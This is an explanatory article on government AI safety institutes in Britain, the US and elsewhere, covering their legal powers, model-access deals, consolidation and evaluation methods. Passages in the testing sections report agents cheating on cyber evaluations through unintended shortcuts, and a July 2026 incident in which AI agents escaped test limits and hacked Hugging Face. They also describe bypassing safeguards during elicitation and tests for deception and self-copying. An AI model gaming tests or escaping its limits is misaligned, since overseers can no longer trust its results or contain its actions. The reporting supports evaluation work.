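# National AI safety institutes and the consolidation of government AI oversight

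## What an AI safety institute is and how it differs from a regulator

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises its government about them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain with something similar. Their names vary and change often. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

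AI safety institutes test AI models, but most currently have no legal right to see them. They rely on companies to give them access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. A regulator, by contrast, has legal power to demand information, impose requirements or punish breaches. Some institutes may become regulators, as people often assume they will.

### Frontier models and the case for public testing

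A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, while a narrow system might only read X-rays. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats this passage as the starting point for the whole institutional model. Because the frontier moves as models improve, an institute that has tested one generation well has to start again with the next.

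In 2023 most testing of these models took place inside the companies that built them. British ministers gave their reasons for changing this in the UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). Developers tested to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests also required secret knowledge that only governments hold, such as knowledge about weapons. And ministers could hardly write good rules for a technology they did not understand. The need for secret knowledge is probably the strongest reason. Nonprofits can check a company's work, and a few had begun to do so by early 2023, but no government will give them its secret files on nerve agents to test whether a model knows the same information.

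The main work of an institute is evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The British founding paper listed four areas for early tests:

- help that a model might give to criminals or weapon makers
- harm to society, such as manipulation or biased output
- the strength of a model's safeguards against determined misuse
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself

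In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the company releases it to the public. Governments value this testing because the company can still fix any problems the testers find.

Besides testing models, institutes research ways to improve the tests and make models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Institutes also advise ministers and officials, and some write standards. In July 2024 the US institute issued draft guidance on how developers should set risk thresholds and guard against theft of their models. Institutes also exchange methods and findings with other governments, and the UK institute considers informing allied governments part of its job. Japan's institute planned from the start to rely on evaluations from partners and do no research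 and development of its own.

The founding paper also said that the institute would not certify any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Most institutes still work this way, largely because of the limits of testing. Testers who get a model to help plan a cyberattack have shown that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that they prompted it badly.

### What each kind of body may demand and forbid

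Institutes, regulators, standards bodies and ministries can all employ similar experts and publish similar documents, but they differ in their powers and in how secure their leaders' jobs are. The table shows the typical case, though individual countries depart from it.

| Body | What it may demand | What it may forbid | Who can dismiss its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Nothing; it asks | Nothing | The host body or the government, usually with no statute in the way |
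| Regulator | Information, under threat of penalty | Conduct or products that break the rules it enforces | Often the government or parliament, but only on grounds or by steps that a statute lays down |
| Standards body | Nothing; firms adopt its documents by choice unless a law or contract binds them | Nothing | Its board or members if private, the government if it is a state agency |
| Ministry | Whatever existing law lets the minister demand | Whatever existing law lets the minister forbid | The head of government, who chooses the minister |

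Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, illustrates the difference. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner could order a company to hand over information, order it to stop using personal data, and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Removing the Commissioner required an address from both Houses of Parliament. The director of the UK institute has no such protection, and the institute has none of the Commissioner's powers over companies. The closest equivalent to such a regulator in AI is the European Union's AI Office, which does some of the same testing as an institute but can also enforce the law.

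An institute is harder to distinguish from a standards body, especially in the United States, where the center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last revised in September 2026, lists testing and evaluation alongside guidelines, standards and best practices. The difference is that a standards body writes down how anyone should test a certain kind of system, while an institute tests a particular model at a particular time and reports what it found.

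A ministry sets policy, spends public money and can put a bill before the legislature. When Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the institute, the science ministry remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and building national capability, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). The institute took on the research and evaluations. This separated the people who measure a model's risks from those responsible for getting AI adopted, though both still answered to the same minister.

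A government's central leadership can steer companies without going through an institute or a regulator, so the formal powers of those bodies don't account for all of the government's influence. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's testing center did not make those choices.

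### When a company declines

If a company refuses to submit a model, the institute has no legal remedy, and the company may release the model anyway. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

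Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, a report The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the gap between the two news reports. Anthropic had been holding back Mythos 5.1 for about two weeks before that.

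An institute in this position can still wait for the public release and test the model as an ordinary customer, but it then loses the chance to have problems fixed beforehand. Even this wasn't possible at first with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organizations. The institute can also study open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found that their skill at cyber tasks was close to that of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So if developers stopped cooperating completely, the institute could still study roughly the level of hacking skill that frontier models had several months before. That would be much better than nothing, but the delay would make it a poor basis for an early warning system.

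Companies have mostly cooperated anyway. Araujo and colleagues suggest that one reason is that firms expect harsher rules if they refuse. Another is that the testing is useful to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

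Legislation would only partly close the gap. The same committee pointed out that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British access law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have had much less power over a model that its maker was offering only to Americans, at the American government's request.

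### Five questions for comparing two bodies

Names and mission statements are a bad guide to what one of these bodies can do. Five questions do better.

1. What is its legal basis? A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature fixes its existence, duties or powers, so that ministers alone cannot remove them. In 2023 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the new institute as being on a "permanent footing", but there was no act behind the phrase. Fifteen months later the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it with a written statement to UK Parliament. A minister who can rename a body that way can probably close it that way too.

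2. Who is the host body? This is the ministry, agency or research institute inside which an institute sits. In 2024 the British institute sat directly in the science ministry, the American one in NIST, and the Japanese one in an information technology agency under the economy ministry. The host usually controls the budget and the hiring rules, and its own priorities tend to seep in.

3. What access to models does it have? It matters which companies take part, how long before release the testers get in, and whether they see only what a customer would see or can also work with the safeguards switched off. It matters just as much who can end the arrangement. Before September 2026 most people would have said "the company".

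4. How much money and how many staff does it have? In 2024 Araujo and colleagues recorded about £100 million and dozens of researchers for Britain, against $10 million and around a dozen staff for the United States. The British sum ran to 2030 and the American one covered 2024/2025, so the annual gap was a good deal smaller than it looks.

5. How free is it to publish? The British founding paper promised to share results where this was safe and appropriate, which leaves plenty of room for silence. An institute that relies on a company for early access to its next model also has a reason to word its criticism of the current one gently, and critics were already worried in 2024 that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Ministers are the other possible brake. The UK institute posts research on its own website, but when the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime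 Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, it was the Prime Minister's Office that published the letter, a day later.

### Four forms of consolidation

Consolidation means bringing AI oversight work under fewer bodies. Politicians and journalists tend to call every form of it "merging", even though some forms are much harder to carry out and to undo than others.

Relocation means moving a whole organization from one ministry or host to another. The UK institute moved from the science ministry to the center of government in July 2026. The staff and their work can stay the same, and a later government can reverse the move.

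In a federation, existing bodies work under one name and one steering group but stay legally separate. France built its institute, INESIA, this way. Each member keeps its own budget and head, and a government can announce a federation quickly because it doesn't have to abolish any existing body.

A merger dissolves existing bodies into one organization with one budget and one head. In 2003, for example, the British communications regulator Ofcom replaced five older bodies covering broadcasting, telecoms and radio spectrum. Reversing that merger would require building five new organizations.

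Legal centralization happens when a law transfers supervisory powers from several authorities to one. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. Those authorities kept their staff and still supervise smaller banks, so this kind of centralization requires legislation but not a merger. An institute with no statutory powers has none to transfer, so most consolidation among institutes has had to take one of the other forms.

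### The "first wave" of 2024 and what became of it

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues made an early attempt to sort these bodies into types. They found seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one, and called the British, American and Japanese bodies a "first wave". All three were part of government, centered on technical work and focused on the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers or overall charge of AI policy. The EU AI Office appeared at the same time, but they left it out of the group because it regulates a whole market. Too little was public about the Canadian and Singaporean bodies to classify them. France, with its stronger interest in innovation, looked as though it might begin a second wave.

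Part of this is still true. Evaluation is the core activity, and in November 2026 the House of Commons committee wrote that the UK institute "is not a regulator".

The focus on safety has lasted less well, at least in the institutes' names. The American body dropped the word from its name in June 2025, four months after the British one. Kyle justified the British change by citing national security and crime. The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests, since it went on to study how conversational AI persuades people, which is only partly a security question.

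Araujo and colleagues also thought that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since governments could threaten tougher enforcement. That threat has weakened in Britain, which still has no legislative framework for frontier AI three years after founding its institute. In September 2026, the British institute's government status became an obstacle. The White House wanted American models withheld from it, as part of a foreign government, until US agencies had finished with them.

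The prediction by Araujo and colleagues that has aged worst is that the institutes, by avoiding regulatory powers, had also avoided much of the political trouble that comes with a field as important as AI. Since then, politicians have renamed the American institute twice and the British one once, moved the British one to a new host, and interrupted its supply of models from abroad. Araujo and colleagues did warn that theirs was a simplified snapshot of a field that could change fast. But they overlooked that an institute with no power over companies still sees what the companies' unreleased models can do, and governments turned out to care a great deal about who sees that first.

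## The first institutes in Britain and the United States, 2023 to early 2024

The British institute grew out of a project to spread the use of AI. On April 24, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023) lists two main jobs for the taskforce, building "sovereign" British capability in these models and getting them used across the economy, starting with pilots in public services. It also includes safety, mostly as a way to earn the trust needed for adoption.

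Ministers modeled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020, with a chair from outside the civil service, authority to decide quickly, and a direct line to the prime minister. They chose Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's June 18 press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), also shows a shift in the taskforce's purpose toward safety research, its focus for the next few months, in time for a global summit that autumn. Hogarth agreed to sell any personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, and AI companies promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

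The comparison with the vaccine taskforce slightly overstated the power of Hogarth's taskforce. The vaccine taskforce could pay manufacturers for what it wanted. Hogarth's also had money, but AI companies weren't selling early access to their models, so it had to ask them for it.

### A "start-up inside government"

Hogarth used that phrase in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which took its new name the day the report came out, September 7. According to Hogarth, the science ministry had about 1,500 civil servants in June but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get this technology right, a claim the taskforce was meant to disprove.

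The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three years to more than 50 in eleven weeks. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put it at 150 shortly before the summit, and the third, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), put it at 168 in January. The measure is crude, since experienced researchers can still write bad tests, but it fits the founders' belief that the government mainly lacked people who had worked on these systems.

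The recruits came from companies, universities and nonprofits. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. Jade Leung came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team at Google DeepMind working on how to keep very capable AI under control, joined in February 2024. By then the institute had 23 technical researchers, and Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute also had some turnover. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had moved to a looser arrangement by February.

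The taskforce also drew on the expertise of early partners such as Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Its advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, along with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. National security officials were therefore involved from the beginning, well before "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name.

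Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. The taskforce's civil service director, Ollie Ilott, had come straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office, and Downing Street's data science team helped set up the taskforce's computing. These ties probably mattered more than the start-up label, because other departments and companies answer requests from a team that can call on the prime minister. Formally, though, the taskforce was an ordinary part of the science ministry. The ministry's top official answered for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers accounted for it to Parliament. In a later post on the AI Security Institute's website, Hogarth mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without giving details.

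### What the British founders wanted it to do

Sunak announced on October 26 that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, and the founding paper followed on November 2. Donelan informed a House of Lords committee that day in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). In the paper's foreword, she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission followed from that view. It was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is an unusual goal for a public body, because an institute could achieve it completely and still prevent no harm if nobody acted on its findings.

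The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute three functions. The first was evaluation. The second was basic research on AI safety, because ministers accepted that tests might never catch every risk and that governments would need other tools. These might include ways to check whether a company was following rules, or to estimate how far testers were underestimating a model.

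The third function was exchanging information. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell each other about dangers they find. The companies also had no clear channel for telling the government. The institute offered to act as a go-between, collecting information from every company and passing on what was appropriate to regulators, other companies and other countries. It would also staff an international scientific report on AI risk, which Bengio agreed to chair.

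Ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would supply evidence to whoever later wrote the rules. They also kept the April 2023 aim, arguing that safer AI would lead to more adoption.

The plan to learn first and legislate later made sense in 2023. Its weakness was that it didn't specify when legislation would follow.

### An executive order and a standards agency

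President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects ranging from workers' rights to fraud. Two neighboring sections cover testing advanced models.

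In one, Biden gave the standards agency NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines for safe AI. These had to cover red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. In the other, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on their most powerful models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies had to disclose:

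- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected it from theft
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what they had done about the results

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. Until officials settled on a better definition, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which no publicly known model had reached. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

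Under the two sections, NIST would write guidance on how to attack a model, and the company would carry out the attack and report the results to the government. Neither section required the company to give outsiders access to the model. Biden also told the Energy Department to build its own tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, so from the start the American government divided the work among several departments.

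The order didn't mention a safety institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced one later that week, while in Britain for the summit. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), she said the institute would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards". NIST was also a practical choice because it already had most of the relevant tasks under the order and had written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies knew. Companies were also used to working with NIST, which couldn't fine them. A freestanding agency would have needed an act of Congress, which would have taken much longer and might never have passed.

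In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had helped write the executive order, as the first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the risk framework at NIST, became chief technology officer. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said the first priority would be "executing the tasks assigned to NIST" in the order. She also said the institute should become a long-term asset for the country, although its first tasks depended on the order remaining in force.

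### The consortium

NIST recruited more openly than Hogarth, who had hired a small team and chosen its partners. In a notice of November 2, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST asked organizations with relevant skills to apply and accepted them first come, first served. Most had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint research with a federal laboratory.

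More than 200 organizations had joined the consortium when Raimondo launched it on February 8, 2024. Shepardson (2024), in *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks*, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and two large banks among the members. Universities, nonprofits and state and local governments also joined. The members were to help write the guidelines that the order required, including those on red-teaming, measuring what models can do, and marking AI-generated content. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* called the consortium the largest collection of testing teams yet assembled.

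Standards bodies often work this way. Companies tend to follow rules they helped to write, and they know things about their own systems that officials don't. The risk is that they will help to write tests they can pass. The consortium's size is also a poor measure of testing capacity, since a bank that wants to use chatbots safely counts as one member and so does OpenAI. Joining committed a company to joint research, but not to giving government testers access to each new model.

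### Comparing the two designs

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to both institutes as they stood in early 2024.

| Question | UK AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decision by ministers | A Commerce Department decision, in support of an executive order |
| Host body | The science ministry | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
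| Access to models | Informal promises from companies | No access promise in its founding announcement; a separate duty on companies to report their own test results to the government |
| Money and staff | Its own research team of about two dozen | New leaders, with NIST staff and consortium members to draw on |
| Freedom to publish | Findings shared "as appropriate" | Public guidelines as its main product |

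The two institutes had equally weak legal bases. Their hosts differed more, and each host shaped what its institute did first. The British ministry wanted to know what new models could do, so its institute began by testing them. NIST works mainly on standards, so the American institute started with guidelines.

The British institute had testers who wanted to examine models themselves, but it couldn't compel companies to give them access. The United States had compulsory reporting, but its institute didn't hold that power, and the reports would contain only what companies had found in their own tests. An institute with both its own testers and the power to compel companies would have been much stronger than either, but it would also have looked a lot like a regulator, which neither government wanted to create.

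The two institutes' publication practices are harder to compare, because they were publishing different things. The American institute wrote guidelines, which people can use only if they can read them, so it had good reason to be open. The British institute tested models, and results about a particular unreleased model can embarrass a company or help an attacker. When Hogarth reported in February 2024 that the British institute had begun pre-deployment testing, he named no model or company.

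### What companies promised at Bletchley

The summit was held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met company leaders to discuss testing. Afterward, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release.

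The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session had agreed, is much vaguer. It says that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and that tests of dangerous abilities "should be conducted before and after" release. It contains no promise by any company to hand over a particular model, to do so by a certain time, or to give it to the British institute. It also refers to governments arranging outside tests of models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. Most of the leading models came from American companies, so a company could read this as giving the American government priority.

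British officials described the deal in stronger terms. A UK government press release presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". The number of companies also varied by source. The chair's statement lists ten names, with Google and Google DeepMind as separate entries. Hogarth counted nine, and a news article from the time counted eight and left out Elon Musk's xAI.

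### The first complaints about access

The first complaints came from the companies. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that several developers wanted the institute to speed up. According to Gale's summary of the story, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (2024), the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. These questions were fair, because a delay of a few weeks can make a company lose its lead over a rival, and the Bletchley statement had answered neither.

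The government replied that it would share findings with developers as appropriate and would expect them to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. It had no power to stop a release if they did not. Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

Marc Warner, the head of Faculty AI, a London company that worked for the institute, told The Guardian that the institute could end up "red teaming everything" and build up a backlog. He thought it would do better to set standards that other governments and companies could test against. The Americans were already trying something similar. The institute acknowledged that it couldn't test every model and said it would test only the most advanced ones.

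In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute their models before release, and only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that Anthropic had released Claude 3, the most powerful public model at the time, without giving the institute a chance to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others at the companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

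Politico's account is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's statement in February that the institute was already testing models from "leading AI companies", in the plural. Both could be true if the institute had started testing some models but not the ones the companies released that spring. Outsiders couldn't tell, because Hogarth hadn't named the companies.

The newsletter first presented the story as proof that companies would drop safety promises when they became inconvenient. Its opening was revised to make the uncertainty clearer after some readers asked whether there had been a promise at all. One reader suspected that the only agreement was the vague Bletchley statement. Another pointed out that the companies, when asked, hadn't denied making a commitment. The companies had probably agreed to something in conversation and then fell short of its spirit, without breaking any published commitment.

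A month later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to settle the matter. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* (2024), the committee wanted a list of the models the institute had tested before release, details of any changes the developers had made as a result, and the names of any companies that had refused access. The magazine asked the science ministry whether the institute had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response.

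Access improved. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. The early trouble therefore looks more like a slow start than a general refusal, though it is unclear from that total how many of the tests came before release.

### What governments could undo without a vote

Almost everything about both institutes depended on decisions by ministers or the president. In Britain, ministers had created the institute, appointed its chair and placed it in their own ministry, and could reverse each of those decisions. They had promised to fund it for the rest of the decade, but only if it could show it still needed the money. It relied on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Officials told Hersey in late 2024 that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more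 companies, but the legislation never came.

The American institute had a more secure host in NIST, which Congress had created and a president can't abolish alone. But the Commerce Department had created the institute itself, Raimondo had chosen its director, and its first list of tasks came from Biden's order. The reporting duty was just as vulnerable to a change of president, because it depended on the president's choice to use the Defense Production Act on AI companies.

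In April 2024, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in law and directed it to develop evaluations and voluntary standards. Congress did not pass it, and Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

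## How the institutes test AI models, 2024 to 2026

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains how the British institute tests a model. (UK AISI is the institute's abbreviation under both of its names.) The method was still changing then, but the order of the steps remains a good guide. The institute gets access to a model, chooses which risks to examine and runs automated tests. It brings in human experts where the results look worrying. It then tells the developer what it found and sometimes publishes the findings.

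### Getting hold of the model

An evaluation begins with a voluntary access agreement. Britain started with the vague statement from Bletchley. On August 29, 2024, the American institute announced firmer agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and safety feedback, which it planned to give together with the British institute. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend, and usually neither can sue the other for falling short. The announcement did not specify a minimum testing period.

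UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists new partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking ability, under an executive order of June 2. Companies can decline to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Date | Parties | What the arrangement covers |
|---|---|---|
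| April 2024 | UK and US institutes | Joint tests, shared research, shared access to models, exchange of staff |
| August 2024 | US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release, joint research |
| December 2025 | UK institute and Google DeepMind | Wider cooperation on research |
| May 2026 | UK institute and Microsoft | Tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, research on society's resilience |
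| August 2026 | White House and American developers | Voluntary tests of hacking ability before release |

According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic gave government testers much more access than customers get. The testers received models at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, and internal security information. This access lets testers find out what a model could do for someone who bypassed its filters.

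Giving evaluators deeper access to a model also creates another way to steal it. Three researchers at RUSI, a London defense think tank, found serious security gaps in the access outside evaluators receive, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A company that hesitates to share an unreleased model may therefore be worried about security rather than hiding something.

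None of these arrangements guaranteed access to the next model, as the British learned with Mythos 5.1. Ticong points out that Anthropic had let the institute test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though it had also limited that version to selected American organizations. The White House's request to keep new models from the British is therefore a likelier reason for the loss of access than the limit on customers. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, following work with developers and the US government.

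British ministers have kept the voluntary system, though AI minister Kanishka Narayan declined to rule out legislation in August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A month later the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

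### Choosing models and risks

UK AISI concentrates on models that it expects to match or beat the best available. One clue is the amount of computing power used in training, because more computing usually produces a more capable model. The institute acknowledged that this method could miss dangerous models that don't stand out in this way.

In its first year, the institute prioritized much the same four areas its founding paper had listed. Under misuse, it focused on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, where the harm could be especially large.

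Before writing a test, the institute's researchers try to map the steps by which someone could cause harm and work out which ones a model might make easier. If they are worried about amateurs, they should write prompts as an amateur would, perhaps by copying them from recorded conversations. They also have to test several kinds of hacking, because a model that is poor at one may be good at another. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, they use a safer substitute and have to show that it predicts the dangerous ability.

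Ideally, the institute would decide in advance which results should trigger action. In 2024, it was still working toward such thresholds. Without them, a company and an institute can disagree about whether a given score matters.

### From question sets to human experts

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests. The model might have to give instructions for a laboratory procedure or explain why one failed. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open answers show more of what the model can do. Experts write a marking guide, a second AI model applies it, and testers check its scores against those of human experts. These tests cover many subjects quickly but don't closely resemble real use, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

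Agent tasks measure what a model can do by itself over many steps. Testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, run commands and recover from errors. Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of data, the flag, in a target computer system. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. To test longer attacks, the institute builds simulated networks called cyber ranges.

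Human experts can explore more freely. In one approach, they follow the steps of a particular crime and see where the model helps. In another, they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how close the model can get to achieving it. This takes so much of the experts' time that they usually try each scenario only once.

The most direct evidence about misuse comes from human uplift studies. Researchers compare how well people do a task with the AI model versus existing tools such as internet search. A model may score highly on biology questions without helping a beginner in the laboratory, and a question set alone wouldn't reveal this. Uplift studies also show which scores on the quicker tests should cause concern. But they are slow, and researchers must find harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

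In October 2024 the institute was trying out three tiers of testing:

- **Light:** automated tests that run in a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting
- **Standard:** tailored prompting, new attacks on safeguards and some work by experts, over one to two weeks
- **Elevated:** full expert testing and sometimes an uplift study, over several weeks

A model with a worrying result in one tier moves on to the next. Going through all three in turn could easily take more than a month, so the companies had good reason to ask in February 2024 how long testing would take. If the light tests miss a danger, the institute may never run the more thorough ones, and in 2024 it didn't know how often that would happen.

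### Why the same model can get different scores

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance. They can rewrite the prompt, train the model further, get around its safeguards, improve its tools or let it work for longer. A determined attacker could do many of the same things, so testers who make little effort will underestimate the danger.

How long a model may work has become especially important. Testers measure this in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's hacking tests from spring 2026 had six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*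 (May 2026).

The institute kept the limit anyway because it makes old and new models comparable. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that the test can't measure how good they are. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and expects that models would do better with more. A score from a tightly limited test is therefore useful for tracking progress but a poor guide to the worst an attacker with a large budget could do.

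Scores can also be too high. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the results reflect that tuning, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for each purpose. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An agent that finds the flag by an unintended shortcut may not have the skill the task was meant to measure.

### Feedback, publication and the joint tests of 2024

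After the tests, the institute tells the developer what it found. This is probably the most useful part of its work, but outsiders see little of it. Ticong reports that Anthropic changed some of its defenses in response to the testers' findings, but it is unclear how many of the flaws the company would have found on its own.

Publication is less predictable. The British institute published a warning about Claude Mythos's hacking ability within a week of Anthropic's decision that the model was too dangerous to release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The American center later tested Chinese models and then stopped publishing results.

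The two institutes published their first joint results in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the report shows how the institutes worked together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The testing may have helped Anthropic before it released the model on October 22, but customers had to wait four more weeks for the results. Although the results were called joint, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and published only the American results for biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

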